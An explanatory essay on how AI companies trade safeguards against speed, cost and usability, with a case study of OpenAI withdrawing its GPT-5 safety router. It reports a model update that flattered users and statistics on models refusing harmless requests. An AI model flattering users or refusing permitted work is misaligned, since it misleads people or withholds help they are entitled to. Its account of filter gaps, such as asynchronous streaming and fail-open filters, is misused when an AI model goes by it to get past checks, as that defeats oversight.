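# When product requirements override AI safeguards, and how companies resolve the conflict

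## What does it mean for a product requirement to veto a safeguard?

Companies that sell AI products put checks around their models to prevent harm, but these checks use computing power, slow responses, turn away some users who meant no harm, and sometimes delay launches. When a check conflicts with a commercial target, someone has to decide which takes priority. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because users who tried it had liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that launching it had been "the wrong call".

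A *safeguard* is any model behaviour, filter, warning, human review or test that a company uses to prevent harm from an AI product. This is broader than the usual technical definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts technical safeguards into methods for building safer models (such as removing dangerous material from training data), methods for controlling models in use (such as filtering inputs and outputs), and tools for tracing AI output (such as watermarks). Our definition also includes a tester's objection or a manager's sign-off, because companies rely on these to prevent harm and can overrule them as easily as they can switch off a filter.

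A *product requirement* is a target for speed, cost, ease of use, growth or release date that a product team must meet. Competition between companies motivates many of these targets but is not itself one. In early 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the commitment to delay now lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Axios reported no speed, cost or release target that the old policy had obstructed. If a change in competitive strategy like this counted as a product requirement, the term would soon cover most of what an AI company does.

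A *veto* is a decision to weaken, remove or withhold a safeguard because it conflicts with a product requirement. A weakened safeguard stays in place but does less. For example, a company might raise the score at which a classifier (a model that labels requests or responses as harmful or harmless) blocks a request, or it might let its testers raise concerns and then launch anyway, as OpenAI did. A company removes a safeguard when it takes a warning off the screen or a human reviewer out of the process. It withholds a safeguard when it has built or tested one but never releases it.

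Outsiders can notice some of these vetoes much more easily than others. Anyone who used the old version can spot a missing warning. A weakened filter is harder to notice because only a setting has changed and the filter still appears in the company's documentation. A withheld safeguard has no public history unless an employee talks or a court orders the company to hand over documents.

### Four tests

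The difficult word in the definition is "because". Companies change their safeguards constantly, for good reasons and bad, and a change that happens to please the product team is not on that account a veto. A decision counts as one if it passes four tests:

1. A working safeguard, or a specific warning, existed at the time.
2. The person who made the decision knew of it.
3. A product reason weighed in the decision.
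4. Nothing equivalent took the safeguard's place.

A safeguard can count as "working" without being flawless. Users get round safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and they can often strip out watermarks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). If only perfect safeguards counted, no company could ever be said to have vetoed one. It seems fairer to ask whether the safeguard reduced harm by a worthwhile amount, or whether testers had good grounds to expect that it would. This can be hard to establish. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its staff and their incentives, so a good benchmark score for one component does not make the product safe. A filter may do well on its benchmark and prevent very little, in which case a company can drop it in good faith. But a company can also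 drop a useful filter and claim that the benchmark was misleading, so results from real use carry more weight here than laboratory scores.

If a company drops a safeguard because it did not work, the decision fails the first test, since users have lost no protection. Safeguards that work but also wrongly block many harmless requests are harder to classify. Dropping one of these without a substitute is a veto, though it may be justified, since the tests do not determine whether a decision was right. A vague unease counts for less as a warning than a specific objection. OpenAI's testers, who did not name the flattery that later caused the trouble, are a borderline case.

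The second test excludes cases where the developers did not know about the problem. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their measure hid it. The harm was serious, but it does not count as a veto because nobody had overruled a warning.

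For a launch approval to count as a veto, the person who gives it must also know of the danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way that division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from people with the authority to act on it. If a tester knew of a danger but the executive who approved the launch did not, the approval was not a veto, even if the company's structure kept the information from the executive. It was a different kind of failure, which needs a different remedy.

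Motives are usually mixed, so a decision meets the third test if a product reason was among those that influenced it. This test is the hardest to prove because people rarely write their reasons down.

Under the fourth test, a company that replaces a list of banned words with a classifier that catches more harmful requests has not vetoed a safeguard. The replacement has to do the same job and be in place at about the time the old safeguard is removed. Neither a promise of future work nor paperwork qualifies. Kroll and colleagues warn of organisations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk.

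### Grading the evidence

Whether a case passes these tests depends heavily on where the information comes from.

Official investigations are the strongest source. Investigators can often compel testimony and documents, and the best are independent of the company they are examining. Barkett and colleagues cite the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model because it is independent of both the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that managers at the regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification process. Outsiders could hardly have learned this any other way. The drawback is that such investigations mostly follow a disaster.

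Companies' own admissions come next. When a company admits that it heard a warning and launched anyway, both facts are probably true, because admitting them is against its interest. Its explanation deserves more suspicion. OpenAI, for example, chose what to publish about the GPT-4o update and summarised its testers' remarks instead of quoting them.

Internal documents that emerge in court are slightly weaker evidence overall, but they can be better evidence of motive than an admission because they were written before anyone needed to make the account look better. However, lawyers choose which passages to present, and a memo that recommends dropping a safeguard does not prove that the person in charge read it, let alone agreed.

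Reporting based on unnamed employees can reveal decisions that left no other record, but readers can't judge what the source saw or whether the source holds a grudge. It helps when independent accounts agree. Barkett and colleagues suggest placing the statements of researchers who left AI developers between 2024 and 2026 on one timeline with policy changes and competitors' moves. Some of those researchers spoke under their own names, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who gave written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024. His testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because others can question him.

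Untested allegations, such as claims in a lawsuit that no court has yet weighed, are the weakest evidence. They are a reason to look into a case, but they cannot settle it.

A single case often mixes these grades. A company may have admitted that it knew of a warning while its motive is still only alleged, so the grade applies to each claim rather than to the whole case.

### What the public record leaves out

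Good evidence about individual cases would still be a poor guide to how often vetoes happen. There is no story to report when a company keeps a safeguard over a product team's objections, or when it quietly removes one and no visible harm follows.

The public record can exaggerate the share of conflicts that end in a veto while undercounting the vetoes themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards and product targets conflict 1,000 times, and that the safeguard is kept 900 times and vetoed 100 times. Suppose also that the public hears of one veto in ten, usually because somebody got hurt, and of one kept safeguard in 300. The public record then holds ten vetoes and three kept safeguards. A reader would conclude that safeguards are vetoed about 77% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, and would miss 90 of the 100 vetoes. Nobody knows the real rates needed to correct the record.

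Barkett and colleagues chose the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how organisations fail but not how often. The record for AI is even less complete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ greatly in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and no standardised external audits check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

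Research on ordinary practitioners corrects some of the bias because it also covers work that never makes the news. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, 106 of which used interviews. The more recent studies describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and risk thresholds that a product must meet before release. They also describe uneven support from employers, and medical experts who worried that speed to market and profit were at odds with patient care. This evidence has its own bias, since about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. Two were controlled experiments. The rest mostly record what people were willing to say about their work, so they give a fair idea of the pressures but not of how often different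 outcomes occur.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

The standard explanation of why safety measures give way under commercial pressure comes from the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke if the point crosses the first edge, and its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second. The third edge is the limit of acceptable performance, and accidents happen beyond it.

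Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move it towards the third edge, even if nobody intends that. People constantly make small adjustments to how they work as conditions change from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. The adjustments that save money or effort tend to stick.

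Layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. When several defences guard against the same accident, a breach of one has no immediate effect because the others still hold. AI developers use the same design when they combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a monitor. A team that pays for one of those filters could remove it and see nothing go wrong for months.

Rasmussen's example was the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. His diagram of its causes includes equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, a changed docking procedure and pressure on the timetable. People in separate departments had tried to cut costs at different times, and none of them could see the combined effect. An ordinary slip then set off the accident. Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented that slip, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

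*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) added a fourth line to the picture, the safety margin that an organisation sets for itself some way inside the real limit. When people cross the margin and nothing happens, the margin moves closer to that limit. A painful and well-publicised accident moves it back in one jump. In the paper's example, a hospital had to cancel an operation after anaesthetising the patient because no intensive care bed was free. Staff had got used to starting surgery in the expectation that one would become available.

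Applied to AI products, this account predicts that companies will gradually weaken costly safeguards in quiet periods, through small steps that each look reasonable to whoever takes them, and abruptly tighten them after scandals. It also predicts that campaigns for a better "safety culture" will work only while someone keeps pushing them. Rasmussen warned that people often use up an added safety margin by adapting to it. He thought the most promising remedy was to make the limits explicit and visible to those who work near them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that because this drift is predictable, designers of AI systems can plan for it and operators can watch for early signs.

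Rasmussen's model of drift is much less useful for judging a single decision. He found in his field studies that separate decisions were very difficult to isolate from the flow of work, and he built a model that does without them. The four tests require a person who knew of a safeguard and chose to give it up, but drift does not. If a safeguard disappears over thirty small adjustments, and nobody who made them knew of a warning, the loss fails the tests and a count of vetoes will miss it.

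The *Challenger* launch of January 1986 shows how the two views can be compatible, and that a veto does not require bad faith. Engineers at a contractor argued against launching because cold weather might make the rubber seals in the rocket boosters fail. NASA's managers, behind schedule, went ahead, and seven astronauts died. By Barkett and colleagues' account, the decision passes all four tests. But they agree with the sociologist Diane Vaughan that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals and each return had made the next approval easier.

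Cook and Rasmussen concede that nobody knows exactly where the real limit lies and that only accidents reveal it unambiguously. Before any harm occurs, the model therefore cannot distinguish a cut that brought a product close to disaster from one that removed some slack. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the original diagram specifies no variables, units or measurable boundaries, and tried to supply them for one narrow case: how often a program repeats its requests to another program. In two test runs, repeats made up 16.67% of requests, against a limit of 50%. The share had been falling in one run and rising in the other, so the share alone did not show whether the system was recovering or drifting. When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20%, the calculated distance to it shrank from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software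 was behaving exactly as before. Measuring an AI company's safeguards presents the same two difficulties: a single reading does not show the direction of change, and the calculated margin depends on where the limit is set. Krasnovsky also did not measure the pressures inside an organisation, which matter most for a veto.

Barkett and colleagues find the same ambiguity with AI developers. Researchers' resignations and companies' rewritten safety policies are equally consistent with drift and with organisations learning as they go. As a partial test, they propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. This test needs a long series of revisions. The timing of a single revision only hints at motive, so establishing the motive also requires evidence of who knew what and why they chose as they did.

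## What does a safeguard cost in delay, computing and blocked requests?

A check can slow a chatbot, use computing and block harmless requests. The size of these effects depends on where in the system the check runs and how strictly the company has set it.

### Where a check can sit

A nurse might ask a chatbot what dose of paracetamol is dangerous for a teenager. The question is harmless from a nurse, but a teenager at risk could ask it too.

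The company can check the prompt before the model starts answering. Prompts are usually short, so this check takes little computing, and blocking a request at this stage saves the computing needed to write an answer. But the check uses only the user's words, and it can miss an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer, or a harmful request that the user has spread over several messages.

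A developer can also train the model itself to refuse requests. OpenAI's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about them, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). This adds no separate system, so the only extra delay is the time the model spends reasoning about the policy. But a user who persuades the model to ignore the policy has also bypassed the safeguard. Developers can instead attach a small classifier to the model's internal calculations. These classifiers can be fast, but *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that each one is tied to a particular version of a particular model.

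An output check examines the answer, so it can catch harm that wasn't evident from the question. But chatbots stream their answers, sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it. The company must either delay text until the check finishes or show it first and risk exposing the user to something harmful.

Finally, the company can review the conversation after the user has received the answer. OpenAI runs its most thorough checker this way in some circumstances, to keep responses fast while still being able to step in. This adds no delay for the user, and a reviewer can notice patterns across many conversations. But the company can't withhold an answer that a teenager at risk has already read.

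Products that chain several AI agents together have further gaps in their checks. In OpenAI's developer kit, input checks run only on the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers not to rely on these checks alone, and to put a check next to any tool that can change something in the outside world.

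### How delay adds up

Suppose the model takes 500 milliseconds to produce its first word and an input check takes 300. If the check has to finish before the model starts, the user waits 800 milliseconds. If both start together, the user waits 500, because the check finishes before the first word is ready. A parallel check adds delay only if it takes longer than the model takes to produce its first word.

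The delay from output checks is harder to hide. If a model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, holding back 50 of them for inspection adds half a second.

| Arrangement | Wait before any text appears |
|---|---|
| No checks | 500 ms |
| Input check, then the model | 800 ms |
| Input check alongside the model | 500 ms |
| Input check alongside, first 50 tokens held back | about 1,000 ms |
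| Input check alongside, whole 500-token answer held back | about 5,500 ms |

Running the output check adds further delay, but this can be very short. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming classifiers. Most of the output check's delay in the last two rows comes from waiting for enough text to inspect. With a 50-token buffer, the user notices this wait mostly once, at the start, because the model keeps writing while the check runs.

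NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o through the chipmaker's guardrail software. The first text arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The streaming runs used the "stream_first" setting, so some of the gain probably came from showing text before checking it.

Parallel input checks, the default in OpenAI's kit, can block a request too late. OpenAI notes that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by then. For the nurse's question, the company would have paid for part of an answer nobody will read. If the check blocks 0.5% of requests, the waste is at most about 0.5% of answers, which most companies could ignore. But an agent that can cancel orders or run commands may have acted before the check finishes. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait for the check when the cost or risk of starting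 it is too high.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a check is too slow. If Azure's content filter is down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, and the customer can find out by checking the response for an error message. This keeps the product running, but it could leave users least protected when the system is under strain, without anyone deciding that at the time. OpenAI, by contrast, advises that agents doing cybersecurity work should not go ahead with an action if its review times out.

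### Streamed text on Azure and Bedrock

Many companies rent their AI models from a cloud provider, and the two biggest providers let customers choose between holding text back for filtering and showing it at once. By default, Microsoft's Azure filters synchronously, collecting the model's output in chunks and releasing each chunk only after it passes the filters. With asynchronous filtering, Azure sends every token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft's *Content filtering* states that some harmful text that the default would have stopped "could be displayed to the user".

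Microsoft guarantees that its warning signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. English averages roughly four characters per token, so that is about 250 tokens, or two and a half seconds of writing at the speed used above. A short set of dangerous instructions could appear in full before the signal arrives. Microsoft recommends that customers have their apps redact the text once the signal comes, which helps only if the user has not read it yet.

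Amazon's Bedrock service offers much the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, which adds some delay, and an asynchronous mode in which chunks "may contain inappropriate content until guardrails scan completes". Customers who switch to the asynchronous mode for speed also lose the ability to mask sensitive information. OpenAI's guardrail library offers a similar choice, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may briefly appear in the faster mode. All three companies make the safer mode the default for output.

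Microsoft now lets many more customers change that default. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced the asynchronous filter only for approved, trusted customers, because of the safety trade-off. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as open to all customers. It suggests the default for cases such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal tools or creative writing. Wider access does not prove that product requirements overrode safety, since Microsoft may have concluded that ordinary customers could handle the risk.

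Some developers may make this choice without much thought. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular developer tools AI SDK, covers text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. It lists switching Azure's filter to asynchronous as one of the fixes users have reported. A developer who does this weakens a safeguard to gain speed. Whether the decision counts as a veto depends on whether the developer knew why the text arrived in chunks.

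How much harm gets through depends on the classifier as well as the mode. Kavumba and colleagues built a classifier that scores an answer after every token, and tested it on 813 unsafe answers. It flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the labelled unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Even when the flag came by the end of the sentence, a user could already have read most of it. Holding back each answer until the classifier had checked all of it would have kept users from seeing any of the flagged answers, but the 4.9% it missed would still have got through.

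### The computing bill

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. An internal model called Safety Reasoner does this reasoning, checking whether content breaks a written policy it is given.

The 16% figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI did not define "total compute". The share may well fall later, because OpenAI said it often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. A product team might still object to a share that large. If the other 84% was used to serve users, dropping the safety reasoning would let the same machines do about 19% more of that work (16 divided by 84). The extra capacity would be hard to ignore during a launch, when chips are often scarce.

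More computing does not always produce a better check. OpenAI tested its models on labelling content under several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. But OpenAI also found that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of the Safety Reasoner approach. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content needs the more compute-intensive check.

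The number of checks also affects delay and computing. Agents on Bedrock check their output every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), so a 1,500-character answer needs about 30 checks. Raising the interval to 300 characters cuts that to five, but the text arrives in larger blocks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a product that passes traffic between apps and models, describes the same tradeoff. Larger buffers need fewer calls to the checking service, but the system takes longer to reject a bad response.

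Blocked requests cost money as well. Azure charges customers for checking a prompt that it then blocks, and for any text the model generated before the filter stopped it. Customers therefore pay even for mistaken blocks, which also annoy users.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a good classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it receives 100,000 harmful requests a day. A classifier that catches 95% of them blocks 95,000 and misses 5,000. The number of harmless requests it blocks depends on its false-positive rate, which is the share of all harmless requests that it blocks.

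| | False-positive rate of 0.5% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5 million | about 500,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 16% |
| Wrong blocks for each correct one | about 53 | about 5 |

For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,500.

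A laboratory test can hide this problem if harmful prompts make up a much larger share of the test set than of real traffic. If half the prompts in a test set are harmful, the same classifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, is right in 99.5% of the cases it blocks. A safety team that sees the test results and a product team that sees the complaints could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the filter works.

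A filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. If it makes 53 wrong blocks for each correct one, it is worth having when stopping one harmful request does more good than 53 wrong blocks do harm. That is easy to believe of a filter that stops instructions for making a biological weapon, if wrongly blocked users only have to rephrase, but much harder to believe of one that stops rude jokes. A single false-positive limit for every kind of harm would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

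The averages also don't show how wrong blocks are distributed among users. If they were spread evenly, a person who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every ten days at the higher rate. But people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as nurses, biologists and security researchers, are likely to get many more than their share.

### The case against over-blocking

Wrongly blocking a message can harm the person who sent it. Azure's filter sorts content into four levels of severity. Microsoft's example of "low" severity in the self-harm category is a message from someone who has lost a friend to suicide, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The default setting blocks content from medium severity upwards, so it lets this message through. A customer who chose the strictest setting out of caution would block it, turning away someone the filter is meant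 to protect.

Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests just because they contain a dangerous-sounding word. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several sets of harmless prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer set. The FalseReject prompts are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The results suggest that unnecessary refusals have become less common in easy cases but are still common in hard ones.

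Some people face those hard cases in their jobs. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, worded almost identically but with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or an especially tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A scientist's access therefore depends heavily on the choice of supplier, though not all of the refusals were mistakes, since some of the targets were risky.

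A refusal is especially disruptive in automated research because it stops the whole job, so a rate of wrong refusals that a person chatting would hardly notice can make an agent unreliable. If each step of a ten-step job has an independent 0.5% chance of a wrong refusal, about 5% of jobs will fail. At 2.8%, the top of the XSTest range, about a quarter will fail.

Product teams therefore have good reason to complain about over-blocking, and safety is part of the reason. Three of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused only one of 75 attempts at requests that any responsible model should turn down. Users who get tired of wrong refusals can switch to a model like these, which gives them almost no protection.

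It is harder to tell whether a company can reduce wrong refusals without letting more harm through. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, an earlier study of 32 models, which found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Their own results are more encouraging. They scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of the riskiest requests it refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in how often it refused overall. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest requests. This measure is a rough guide because it counts every refusal of a high-risk target as correct, although the requests described legitimate research. But the results suggest that some refusals add no protection. A company that removes those refusals has not overridden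 a safeguard, because its users are no less safe than before.

Other refusals do come with better protection. Kavumba and colleagues trained their classifier in several ways. The most cautious version missed 3.8% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones that resembled them. The most permissive version missed 8.6% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. A product team choosing between those two would be weighing users' protection against fewer complaints.

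## When have speed and running costs decided?

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, software that decides which of several models answers a message, to replace a cluttered menu of models. The router sent easy questions to a fast, cheap model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers and can take minutes. In December, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and from subscribers to Go, a $5 plan. By then, OpenAI was also using the router to protect people in distress.

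### How the router became a safeguard

In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle such topics with extra care. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a software blog, the system chose a model separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

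If a user asks for help with a job application and then writes that they see no reason to go on living, the router should send the second message to the more careful model. If the user then asks about fonts, the fast model may answer again. The protection therefore depends on the router detecting distress in each message.

Some users disliked the switching. Turley was responding to "strong reactions" over answers from GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following. OpenAI kept the system, and a month later its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) listed the router among the company's measures for sensitive conversations.

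### Why OpenAI withdrew it

In its release note of 11 December, OpenAI said free and Go users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest model in its series, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was "to maximise choice", as quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*.

WIRED reported a different reason for the rollback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced daily active users, one of OpenAI's main measures of success, because people did not want to wait for reasoning models. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

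These explanations could both be true, since people who dislike waiting may complain and leave. But the claim that users left comes from one anonymous source, and The Decoder gives no figure for it. OpenAI had also already added a milder remedy for impatience, an "Answer now" button that lets users cut the model's reasoning short.

The evidence on cost is more indirect. Soon after the August launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks quoted by Willison that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Reasoning models cost more to run, so the router must have raised OpenAI's costs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats saving money as the motive. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI did not give cost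 as a reason.

Altman's figures also predate safety routing, so they reflect only the router's original use. Safety routing alone probably cost much less. Suppose a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one. If the router sends 5% of all messages to the reasoning model, the total cost rises by 45%. If it sends only the 0.2% that suggest distress, the total rises by 1.8%. These shares are invented, but they show how a company could drop most of an expensive router and keep the part that protects people. Similarly, the source blamed the loss of users on the wait for answers to complex questions, and did not say that safety routing alone had driven anyone away.

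The menu was a poor substitute for the router in either role. Before the router, fewer than one in 100 free users used a reasoning model on a given day. If people returned to their old habits, at least six in seven of the free users who had been getting reasoning answers would lose them. Someone in a crisis is even less likely to open a menu and choose a more careful model.

### Was it a veto?

The first of the four tests is whether a working safeguard existed. OpenAI had deployed safety routing and publicly described it as a protection, which is good evidence that the company thought it worked. The evidence that it reduced harm is weaker. Turley announced a test that had only just begun and gave no results.

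OpenAI probably did remove the safety routing, although its December note mentions only automatic switching "for reasoning". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also stopped forwarding distressed users to models better suited to them. OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety benchmarks, and it would not have needed that defence if safety routing had continued for everyone.

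The same defence settles the second test, because it shows that OpenAI had considered the effect on safety. The third test does not depend on the anonymous source, because OpenAI's own explanation, that users preferred the standard experience, is a product reason. That explanation applied to the router as a whole, but a company that knowingly gives up a safeguard along with an unpopular feature still does so for a product reason.

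The fourth test, whether something equivalent replaced the safeguard, is the hard one. OpenAI's argument is sound in principle. If the fast model handles a suicidal user as well as the slow one does, sending that user to the slow one only adds a wait. Published results give it some support. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's research, GPT-5.2 Instant scored about the same as reasoning models or higher on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

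"Most" means the fast model may have done worse on some benchmarks, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. Comparing how often each model missed real users' distress, before and after the change, would be better evidence.

OpenAI's later decisions weaken its case. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router in December, which could mean just that they were willing to wait for better answers. But when OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for them too, in September 2026, it this time made an exception: its *ChatGPT release notes* state that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". So by then OpenAI could separate safety routing from reasoning routing, and it still thought safety routing was worth having nine months after GPT-5.2 Instant had supposedly made it unnecessary for free users.

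On this evidence, the withdrawal was probably a veto. OpenAI knew what it was giving up and had a product reason to do it, and its claim to have replaced the protection is plausible but incomplete. This conclusion would change if OpenAI showed that free users in distress got equally good answers after 11 December.

### What free users got in 2026

The September 2026 note covers Plus and Pro, but leaves unclear whether safety switching also applies to free and Go users. OpenAI announced no return of the router for those users in its notes from late June to October 2026. In August they got a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats, and a "Think" button for harder questions. The button makes reasoning easier to access again, but users still have to request it.

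In May 2026 OpenAI described another way it had strengthened the default model, a system that gives the model summaries of safety-relevant context in a user's conversations so that a worrying remark is less likely to be overlooked later. OpenAI found that the system improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default, by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

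Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the added context. If that holds in everyday use, OpenAI has found a safeguard that avoids the router's main drawback. But it came five months after the router's withdrawal, too late to count as a replacement under the fourth test. The size of the gains also suggests that a fast default model could still have improved a lot in the conversations that safety routing had covered.

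Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning, and to add further findings as it goes. A company that routes a distressed user to a slower model may therefore no longer have to make that user wait as long for a reply to begin.

### The people who read the worst chats

Some conversations need a person's judgement, but people are slower and more expensive than any model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to "a small team" of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. The document says the model itself is built to direct users who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Those users' safety depends heavily on how well the model answers, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

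A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and OpenAI did not see how common disturbing conversations had become. OpenAI had no such search to give up, so this was a serious gap rather than a case of product requirements overriding a safeguard.

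Pulitzer Center's later report *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as "a tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI's own statements confirm that the team is small, but the claim that it is overwhelmed comes from the reporting. Even if that claim is right, the shortage of reviewers would count as a veto only if a manager who knew about the backlog had refused to pay for more, and the Pulitzer Center's summary contains no such allegation.

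Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to show that OpenAI does pay for people to read users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve its models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, puts their number in the hundreds.

The contrast is uncomfortable for OpenAI because it suggests that the company can find many people to read conversations when the work improves the product. But it does not prove that OpenAI understaffed the safety team. Judging whether a stranger is about to commit violence takes different training from helping to improve a model, and mistakes can do more damage. A larger safety team would also mean more strangers reading people's most private conversations, which is another reason to limit its size.

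### How a budget can hollow out human review

A company can keep human review in its policies but make it almost ineffective. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and a classifier flags one in 10,000 for review, or 10,000 cases a day. If a reviewer can read 200 cases a day carefully, the company needs 50 reviewers, but its budget might cover only 20.

Those 20 reviewers clear 4,000 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 6,000. After 30 days, 180,000 cases are waiting, and a new case at the end of the queue will wait 45 days. If someone was planning an attack that week, the review would come too late. Putting the most urgent cases first would help, but only if the classifier can identify them.

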